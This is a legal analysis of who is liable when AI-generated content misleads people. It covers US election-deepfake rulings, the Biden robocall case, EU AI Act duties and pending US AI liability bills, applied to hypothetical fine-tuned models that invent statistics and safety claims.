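In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, California's election deepfake law. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing this. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means, and he held that AB 2839 did not. It punished content merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, and it covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped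 one.

Mendez's most serious objection to AB 2839 was that it let too many people sue. Defamation law limits claims to people whose reputations suffered, whereas AB 2839 gave a claim to almost anyone who saw the video. This objection also weighs against filling the gap in the campaign case by giving voters a right to damages. Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, including one under which only a harmed candidate could sue and one limited to checkable facts about when, where and how to vote.

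Mendez struck down AB 2655 on different grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that the judge ruled for the platforms and content creators in August 2025. The ruling was based on Section 230, a federal statute that stops states from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. The statute protects a platform that carries the 70% message, but not the campaign that wrote it. California has appealed. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers, lists the opponents' brief of March 2026 as the latest step.

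| Law | What it does | Latest ruling or step |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election audio and video; any recipient can sue | Unconstitutional, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Makes platforms remove or label deepfakes | Struck down, August 2025; appeal filed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Restricts deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Unconstitutional, January 2026 |
| Minnesota | Bans deepfakes near elections | Enforceable while two challenges continue |
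| Montana | Requires disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content | Blocked for one committee and its coordinator, September 2026 |
| New Mexico | Requires disclosures on AI-generated content | Challenge filed, August 2026 |

A federal judge held Hawaii's law on deceptive election deepfakes unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law seems well suited to careless campaigns, since it covered people who distributed deceptive media recklessly as well as those who meant to deceive.

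Minnesota's deepfake law has lasted longer, although the Eighth Circuit didn't decide whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the court's reasons for leaving the law in force. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so they don't meet the law's definition of a deepfake and he wasn't at risk under it. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label, was at risk but waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. X Corp. has brought its own challenge, and Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that a judge denied the company an early ruling in its favor in December 2025. The Eighth Circuit's August ruling on false statements about voting will make the deepfake law harder to defend too, since that law doesn't require that anyone believe the fake.

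The law's wording is still useful for deciding who is liable for a deepfake. It applies to a person who spreads one, or who contracts to spread one, and who knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake. It would cover a consultant hired to send out fake recordings, but not a marketing firm that only trained the model.

Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that Judge Susan Watters barred Montana officials from enforcing the state's law against a political committee and its coordinator, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator. The ruling left them free to run their AI-generated ads in the November 2026 legislative races, but other Montana campaigns still had to comply with the law. The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* covers a similar dispute, in which a satirical website objects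 that a label "spoils the joke". That objection doesn't apply to the 70% message, but a label wouldn't tell voters that the figure was wrong.

### What a candidate or a state can still pursue

The councillor has the best claim, because a false attendance record damages a politician's reputation. But since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, rather than carelessly failing to check it.

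This can favour campaigns that don't check their AI-written messages. A campaign that publishes whatever its model writes, and never looks at the council's records, has a good defence. If it tests the model and finds invented statistics in 60 of 1,000 drafts, the councillor has some evidence that it doubted the model's output. Once the councillor sends over the attendance records, a campaign that keeps using the figure will have trouble claiming that it believed the model.

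The marketing firm is less likely to be liable, since it published nothing and had no view on the councillor's attendance. Its general knowledge that the model sometimes invents figures probably falls short of actual malice about this figure.

States can also try to punish false information about voting itself, such as a wrong election date. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that they may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, and Mendez treated such a law as a plausible alternative to California's. Stras read the 2018 remark more narrowly, holding that it applies only if a ban otherwise complies with the First Amendment. His case involved a real dispute about what Minnesota's constitution means, and a court might be less lenient toward someone who gives voters the wrong election date. Even so, a statute like Minnesota's requires knowledge and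 intent. If a model invents a polling date and nobody at the campaign notices, there is no violation, at least until a complaint alerts the campaign to the error.

Laws against impersonating a candidate are another option, and there is a real case in which a state tried one.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. He was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden. Phillips denied knowing about the calls and disavowed them.

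Making and delivering the calls involved several people and companies. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), Kramer allegedly hired Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Another company passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, a Texas carrier, which put them on the telephone network.

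The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, had to decide who was responsible for the calls, since Kramer hadn't physically placed any of them. The agency looks at all the circumstances and asks whether a person was so involved that it should treat them as having initiated the call. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer admitted to writing the script, hiring the person who cloned the voice, choosing the number that would appear on voters' phones, and directing a company to send the calls. The number he chose belonged to a well-known local political operative who had no part in the scheme.

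| Party | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Planned and directed them | $6 million FCC fine; acquitted of state crimes |
| Paul Carpenter | Made the recording | No FCC penalty |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls | $1 million settlement |
| ElevenLabs | Made the voice-cloning software | No FCC penalty |
| Phillips campaign | Employed Kramer at the time | No FCC penalty |

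The FCC (2024) proposed Kramer's fine in May 2024 for disguising the caller's number, and imposed it in September. It also sought $2 million from Lingo for failing to follow rules on verifying callers. Lingo settled for $1 million, WBUR (2024) reports. The FCC said the two actions concluded its investigation, so it took no action against the toolmaker.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted him on every charge, although he admitted creating the calls. Juries don't give reasons, but the defence could point to two unusual facts: the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned the primary, and Biden's name wasn't on the ballot. The FCC's fine is a separate civil matter, so the acquittal doesn't cancel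 it.

Both penalties came from telephone rules. Neither depended on whether the message was false, and neither would have applied if Kramer had posted the recording online. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections, so campaigns, their vendors and AI developers have to deal with outdated rules written for other problems.

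The telephone rules have one advantage for voters, which is that a person who receives an illegal call can claim $500 under the federal robocall statute without proving any loss. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under that statute. If the campaign's model read its 70% message aloud in calls to voters who hadn't agreed to them, each voter might have a claim, whether or not they believed the message.

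Kramer's case was also easier than the campaign version because one person had planned the deception. With the 70% figure, the marketing firm chose the training and the campaign chose the audience, but nobody planned the lie. The FCC's test of involvement would point to the campaign, which decided what to send and to whom. ElevenLabs's position suggests that a developer faces little risk from this kind of enforcement when someone misuses its general-purpose tool. It is weaker evidence about the risk to a marketing firm that trained its model specifically to move votes.

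### Can a toolmaker be liable for lawful speech?

If a state tried to hold the marketing firm liable for the 70% message, the firm would argue that the state can't punish a company for supplying the means to write a sentence the campaign can lawfully publish. Otherwise, a government could suppress speech by punishing the suppliers. The Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), when it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers.

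The practical effects are also a reason not to hold the firm liable. If fear of lawsuits led developers to refuse political customers, honest campaigns would lose the tool too. Wealthy campaigns could hire more writers, so the burden would fall mostly on small ones.

The reply is that training a model is conduct rather than speech. Before any message existed, the marketing firm chose a reward based on votes, without regard to accuracy. A rule about rewards doesn't restrict what anyone may say. Companies that deal in speech still have to obey ordinary laws. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

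This reply works well when the duty doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A state could require firms that train models to persuade people to keep their training records, test for invented claims and give customers the results. The reply is much less convincing as a basis for damages. To calculate what the firm owed for the 70% message, a court would have to decide that the message was false and that it persuaded people, which looks a lot like punishing the speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out damages awarded under an ordinary tort against protesters at a soldier's funeral, because their speech concerned public issues. A testing duty would also be easier to defend if it covered sales models as well as election models, since a rule for elections alone singles out speech on one subject.

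Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block the law, and that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. A win for California would make it easier to require disclosure about training, but it wouldn't settle whether a developer can owe damages for what a model writes.

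The firm's argument fails when the First Amendment does not protect the message itself. If the campaign is liable for defamation, or for knowingly sending voters to the wrong polling place, the First Amendment does not automatically protect a supplier that knew what the campaign was doing.

### Election rules in the European Union

EU law regulates AI systems for influencing voters without requiring proof that a message was false. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act include AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote.

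This puts the marketing firm in a very different position than in the phone case. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, however little computing it uses, so a two-hour training run could be enough. If the firm delivers a finished tool for writing to voters, it is the provider. If it hands over only the weights, or sells a general marketing tool that the campaign then uses on voters, the campaign may be the provider instead. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider would have trouble meeting the accuracy requirement with a model that often invents statistics.

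The annex excludes systems whose output doesn't reach people directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. A campaign might argue that voters aren't directly exposed to a draft that a staff member has edited. That argument seems fair for a speech the staff has substantially rewritten, but not for thousands of messages that someone approved with a click.

None of these duties apply yet. The omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, which is after France's presidential election in April 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

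The act's ban on harmful manipulation and deception has applied since February 2, 2025, and the omnibus did not delay it. But the ban fits the 70% message poorly. A campaign might be purposefully deceptive if it told its model to invent statistics, but probably not if it trusted the model. It is also an open question whether a vote cast on false information counts as significant harm.

Since August 2026, the act has also required disclosure when a business or campaign publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception gives campaigns a reason to read what their models write, but a reviewer who doesn't check the figures could still miss the error.

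Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Each political ad needs a label and a notice stating who paid for it, how much they spent and which election it concerns. Campaigns can use personal data to target online ads only with the person's explicit consent, and they can't build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. The notice must disclose whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad but doesn't have to disclose whether AI wrote it, and the regulation doesn't require political ads to be true.

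The regulation could still help the councillor, because companies that prepare or publish political ads must keep records of their work for seven years. A marketing firm that wrote the messages itself would probably have to keep such records, but one that only supplied a model could argue that it never prepared an ad.

Some member states regulate false information directly. Under a 2018 French law, a judge can order a halt to the spread of false information online in the three months before a national election, and has 48 hours to decide. The law applies only if someone is spreading the claim deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. A campaign that sent the 70% figure to a million voters believing it was true would have a reasonable defence until the councillor produced the attendance records.

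## How American AI statutes and bills divide responsibility

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when an AI system causes harm, so ordinary tort, contract and consumer law decides most of the phone case. Several states have passed AI laws that affect the case slightly. Members of Congress, an Illinois state senator and an advocacy group have proposed bills that would change the outcome much more, and two of these bills count a purely financial loss as harm.

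Under several of the proposals, responsibility depends on whether the base model's developer should have expected the fine-tuning. A developer that publishes its weights and invites businesses to adapt them can hardly deny that it expected fine-tuning.

### State laws already passed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer, the marketing firm and the retailer. The statute creates no new claims, and defendants keep their other arguments, including that another company was at fault. The marketing firm therefore can't argue that its model invented the battery cut-off on its own, but it can still argue that the base model would have invented it anyway, and offer a comparison of the two models as evidence.

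Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower statute in 2026. The new statute divides liability only for discrimination, so that rule would matter to a firm that fine-tuned a model to screen job applicants, but not to buyers or voters deceived by a model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require companies that train the largest models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. State officials enforce both laws, and an injured buyer can't sue under either.

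SB 53 covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than a hundredth of the threshold, and the marketing firm's training adds almost nothing. Even if the firm fine-tuned a model above the threshold, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the firm, because the law applies only to companies that used that much computing themselves. A covered developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model. Neither state's law assigns responsibility for harm from a model that somebody else altered.

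### The AI LEAD Act and the missing fine-tuner

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developer of a harmful AI system. It covers nearly all machine-learning software, however small the model. A claimant could win by proving that the harm resulted from any one of these:

1. The developer designed the system carelessly.
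2. The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not match an express warranty that the developer gave about it.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. In that case the developer is liable however careful it was.

Harm includes financial injury, which removes the silicone buyers' main obstacle, but they could still lose. A design or warning claim requires proof that the system was "not reasonably safe", and a court might decide that a model that describes plastic as silicone is inaccurate rather than unsafe. The warranty claim does not help them, because it covers promises about the AI system, not the phone case. The injured buyer has a much easier case, because a model that makes up a safety device is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

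The bill's two categories, deployer and developer, don't clearly cover the marketing firm. A deployer uses or operates the system, as the retailer does. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" it, but the bill defines a substantial modification as a change made by a deployer. If the marketing firm only trains the model and hands it over, its change arguably doesn't count, however large it is.

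The injured buyer could argue instead that the firm designed the model, since the bill's definition of design includes choosing training data and fine-tuning. This is probably the better reading. The firm would reply that if all fine-tuning were design, the bill would not need its separate rule that makes a deployer liable as a developer when it substantially modifies a system. But that rule would still cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting the model to a payment system. Legislators could settle the question by naming fine-tuners in the definition of developer.

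Under the bill's definition, a change is a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it and it alters the system's purpose, use, function or design. An open licence that permits modification authorises the marketing firm's training, so the base model's developer can't rely on the bill's exception for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification".

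Even a developer that had banned fine-tuning would have trouble satisfying the word "solely". In the earlier example, 4 of the base model's 1,000 drafts already promised a cut-off, so the buyer could argue that the fine-tuning wasn't the only cause. The developer would do better to argue that its model wasn't defective on release.

If the retailer does its own fine-tuning, it is plainly a deployer, but it hasn't made a substantial modification because the developer authorised the training. Unless a court accepts the argument about design, the retailer could leave the case even though it chose to reward sales and ignore accuracy, and the base model's developer would have to defend the case alone.

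A retailer that only writes prompts can probably leave the case too. A court must dismiss a deployer that neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system, provided the developer is in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer can't be held liable for the harm, the retailer owes whatever the developer would have owed. The rule is written for a single developer. If the marketing firm and the base model's developer both count, it's unclear whether the retailer can leave once the richer one joins.

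Dismissal would end only the federal claim. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would override state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly allows states to give stronger protection. The buyers could therefore still sue the retailer for breach of warranty or under a state consumer statute. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

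In the campaign version, damage to reputation counts as harm under the bill, so the councillor accused of missing 70% of votes could try suing the marketing firm for careless design without proving actual malice. The suit would probably fail, because in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court required a public figure to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress, not defamation. A misled voter might cite the bill's coverage of "distortion of a person's behavior", but the distortion has to be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and distortion caused by one false statistic probably isn't.

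### A model bill that keeps the developer responsible

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, takes a firmer position on fine-tuning in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026. The bill has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

Under the bill, the developer of the base model is its manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. "Routine fine-tuning" never counts as a substantial alteration, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. For open weights, this second exclusion covers almost anything a customer might do.

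Comparing the two models would therefore help the developer less than it does under common law. The developer would still be the manufacturer even if it proved that the false promise appeared only after fine-tuning. But it could argue that its conduct did not cause the fire, because each company is liable only to the extent that its acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm.

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the model bill clearly classifies the marketing firm. A company that fine-tunes a model for resale is a distributor. If the model is defective, distributors can be jointly and severally liable with developers and deployers.

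All of this applies only to frontier models, and it's doubtful that a small sales model is one. The bill sets no computing threshold for the model itself. Instead, the model has to meet two conditions:

- It can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning.
- If it operated without meaningful human control, it could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

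A model with eight billion weights easily meets the condition about tasks. The injured buyer would argue that the fire proves the model could cause substantial injury. If that were enough, nearly every chatbot would be a frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated concern about "unprecedented capability" in the hands of a few developers. A court would more likely require evidence of dangerous abilities that a small model lacks.

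Fine-tuning might even take a model outside the bill, which excludes models designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. A model that only writes product pitches seems to fit this exclusion. The buyer would answer that the base model was built for general use and the fine-tuned version can still do other things. If the marketing firm won this argument, specialising a model would weaken the claims of the people it injures.

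If a model qualifies, the bill treats its harmful outputs as its product, which would help the injured buyer with the dispute in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot's words are part of a product. The bill would do little for the silicone buyers, because it leaves each state's economic-loss rule in place.

### Illinois SB 3502

The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, which Illinois state senator Rachel Ventura introduced as SB 3502 in February 2026, resembles the AI LEAD Act. The Illinois bill covers every generative AI system and counts financial injury as harm.

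A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "material and substantial change" to the system. The bill doesn't define the phrase but excludes uses the developer intended. If the developer specified no intended use, a court would infer one from the model's target market and how the developer distributed it. A developer that advertises open weights to businesses probably intends marketing as one use.

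Many small retailers would be exempt because the definition of deployer excludes any business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. A ten-person shop that sold 100,000 phone cases would be exempt on headcount alone. Developers get no such exemption, and the term includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, so a ten-person marketing firm that did so could face full liability.

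The bill as introduced has a serious drafting problem. It joins three grounds for liability with "and", so its wording requires a plaintiff suing a developer to prove a careless design, careless warnings and a broken warranty. If a court applies that wording literally, the injured buyer loses, because neither the developer nor the marketing firm gave the buyer any warranty about the model. But a court might instead treat the three grounds as separate kinds of claim, as the bill's synopsis suggests.

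A design claim also requires a practical alternative that would not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its "intended and legitimate users". The marketing firm would argue that the penalty Wei and colleagues tested doesn't qualify, because it removed much of the gain in persuasiveness. The buyer could avoid most of this argument by instead proposing a filter that blocks invented safety claims, which a retailer has no legitimate reason to make.

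### Bills about agents and safe harbours

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

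That would spare the injured buyer from proving what a careful company's tests would have found. But the draft concerns agents, and a model that writes pitches for a person to publish may not count as an agent. A system that writes and posts pitches without review fits that category better.

Hawley has also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main federal hacking law and make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

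The bill wouldn't apply to a false sales pitch, but its standard for developers would work well for one. Under that standard, a marketing firm would be liable if it should have known about invented safety claims and skipped the before-and-after test. The standard for operators would be too lenient on the retailer, which consumer law already holds responsible without proof that it knew about the claims.

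Safe-harbour bills instead shift losses away from developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect a developer from civil liability when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve clients. In return, the developer would have to publish information about its model. The bill's text on congress.wiki preserves state claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Protecting the developer makes some sense when a trained professional decides how to use the model's output for a client. Writing sales copy isn't a licensed profession, so nobody in the phone case would qualify as a learned professional.

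SB 3502 offers weaker protection. A deployer that documents its testing, reduces foreseeable risks and discloses them can benefit from a presumption that its product isn't defective, which the claimant can rebut. This fits the phone case better than the RISE Act does, because it rewards deployers for running the test that would have caught many of the false claims.

### What has to be foreseeable

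Suppose two developers released similar base models with open weights for businesses to adapt, one in January 2024 and the other in January 2026, after El and Zou had published their experiment. How the word "foreseeable", or a close equivalent, affects each developer depends on what they had to foresee.

| What the developer had to foresee | 2024 release | 2026 release | Effect if it was foreseeable |
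|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning itself (AI LEAD Act) | Yes | Yes | The developer loses the exception for substantial modification |
| The change in the model's behaviour (Future of Life Institute bill) | Arguable | Yes | The developer remains the manufacturer |
| The danger to buyers (warning claims under the AI LEAD Act and SB 3502) | Arguable | Yes | The developer may be liable for not warning |

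Foreseeability counts against the base model's developer in every row. Under the AI LEAD Act, the 2024 developer loses the exception because it expected customers to train its model, even if nobody yet knew that sales training could make a model less truthful. A fairer test would be whether the developer could foresee the danger. The Future of Life Institute's general test comes close to this, but its exclusion of routine fine-tuning removes most of the benefit.

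A developer might try to shift the loss by forbidding licensees to train its model for sales. Under the AI LEAD Act, such training would then be unauthorised, but the developer would still have to show that it couldn't reasonably have anticipated the training.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. If each company had to act on what it could foresee, the marketing firm would probably bear the largest share of the responsibility.

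### Contracts that waive or shift liability

Both the AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill limit what companies can do by contract. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer can't use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the system causes. The same ban applies to terms and conditions. If a retailer's terms prohibited class actions, the silicone buyers could probably still bring one under the act, which matters because each of them lost only about $6, too little to justify suing alone.

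The rule on deployer contracts may not cover a contract between the base model's developer and the marketing firm, for the same reason that the firm's training may not be a modification. The rule on terms and conditions is broader and could cover the standard disclaimers in open-weight licences, although a court would have to decide whether it's unreasonable for a company that gives its model away to disclaim liability.

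The model bill voids any promise to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill, but a developer could still promise to cover the liability of the marketing firm or the retailer. The bill also voids terms that choose the forum for a claim in advance. Companies would challenge that provision if it blocked arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. The AI LEAD Act would be less vulnerable to that challenge, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute.

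### Results for the phone case

The table covers a case with an open-weight base model, a separate marketing firm and a retailer that only writes prompts. It includes claims under each statute or bill, but not the ordinary state claims that would exist without them.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Silicone buyers | Injured buyer | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | No new claim | No new claim | All three lose the autonomy defence |
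| Colorado's AI statute | Enacted | Not covered | Not covered | None of them |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | In force; effective January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | None of them, if the model is small |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill | Possible claim | Good claim | Marketing firm if it "designed" the model; otherwise the developer |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Model text for states | Probably no claim | Good claim if the model qualifies | Developer, then marketing firm |
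| Illinois SB 3502 | Introduced February 2026 | Possible claim | Uncertain because of "and" | Marketing firm if it "designed" or "substantially modified" the model |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Uncertain | Good claim if the model is an agent | Whichever company counts as developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal bill | Not covered | Not covered | None of them |
| RISE Act | Federal bill | No effect | No effect | None of them gains protection |

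Covering the campaign version in the table would add little, because only the AI LEAD Act and SB 3502 expressly count damage to reputation as harm, and the First Amendment would limit the councillor's claim under both.

### The arguments for and against developer liability

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The comparison works for a base model that was unsafe on release. It's less helpful when another company has fine-tuned the model before people use it.

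Advocates also argue from incentives. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the AI LEAD Act because product liability gives companies a reason to consider safety throughout design, not only after something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute adds that only frontier developers have access to the design choices, training data and test results, and that they use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. This argument is strong when only the developer can inspect the model. With open weights, however, the marketing firm holds the data and the reward used in the training that changed the model's behaviour, so it's often in the best position to prevent the harm.

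Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at a September 2026 Senate hearing, several of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China. These general concerns do little to settle which company should pay for a false safety promise.

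A narrower version is more persuasive. A rule based on expected fine-tuning burdens open-weight developers most. If American companies stopped publishing weights, retailers might turn to foreign models whose developers are harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act's rule on missing developers could then make the retailer pay.

Law professors interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) would give fault a larger role in deciding liability. Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful, but he expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing. Anat Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

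LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm told the September hearing that Congress should impose strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths linked to AI cyber incidents. Limiting strict liability to serious injuries is a sensible compromise that could extend beyond hacking. If it covered sales models, a seriously injured buyer would not have to prove carelessness, but a developer would not be automatically liable for every sales pitch that misstated what a product was made of.

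### Whether Congress should override state law

Congress could also block state bills like these. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large frontier developers would face national transparency and audit rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as raising the leading state rules to a national standard.

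Most of the buyers' existing claims would probably survive the draft federal act. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advises companies not to assume that the draft would remove the complications of state law, particularly for product liability, contract and consumer protection. A state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill would be more vulnerable because it singles out the developers of particular models. AB 316 would be easier to defend because it only removes a defence and applies equally to companies that just use AI.

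A separate Senate proposal could leave a larger gap. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. They had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the final bill overrode state liability rules for all models, people harmed by a small sales model would lose state protection, and no federal duty would replace it. The bill should override only the state rules that it replaces with federal ones.

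### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will need new lead sponsors to be reintroduced, because neither Durbin nor Lummis ran for re-election in November. Hawley and Murphy remain in the Senate, so their bill on hacking has a better chance of being reintroduced.

President Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. But Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Relying on existing law would leave the silicone buyers without a tort claim against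 the marketing firm in most cases.

A narrow federal law on hacking or catastrophic risk therefore looks more likely in 2027 than a general law on AI liability, and it would not change who is liable in the phone case. The states could act sooner. The Illinois General Assembly's term also ends in January, so if SB 3502 hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again and could change "and" to "or".

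## Dividing the damages: shared liability, contracts, insurance and insolvency

Until legislators pass one of these bills, each state's existing rules on shared fault determine how the developer, the marketing firm and the retailer divide the injured buyer's $1 million. The rules matter most when one company can't pay. If a jury assigned 10% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the marketing firm and 60% to an insolvent retailer, the buyer would collect $400,000 in some states and the full $1 million in others.

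### How a jury sets the percentages

Nearly every state uses some form of comparative fault, which ties each party's responsibility to its share of the blame. *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher*, a Michigan Supreme Court opinion by Boyle, explains how this works under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977. The jury first decides the buyer's total damages, ignoring any fault by the buyer. It then gives each party a percentage of the total fault, considering how the party behaved and how closely that behaviour was connected to the damage.

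A percentage of fault therefore differs from an attributable fraction. In the earlier example, the marketing firm's training accounted for 93% of the fine-tuned model's promises of a cut-off, but that figure only compares two models. The jury also has to weigh the firm's failure to run an inexpensive test and the retailer's failure to read its pitch. No formula converts one number into the other, and two juries could reach different percentages on the same evidence.

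### When the retailer can't pay

Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $100,000, the marketing firm pays $300,000, and the buyer loses the retailer's $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the buyer can collect the whole $1 million from either solvent company, which can then seek contribution from the other. If they split the missing share in proportion to fault, each pays:

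total damages × own percentage ÷ combined percentage of the solvent companies

The developer pays 10/40 of the total, or $250,000, and the marketing firm pays 30/40, or $750,000.

*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability and 14 with several-only liability. The other 29 mix the two.

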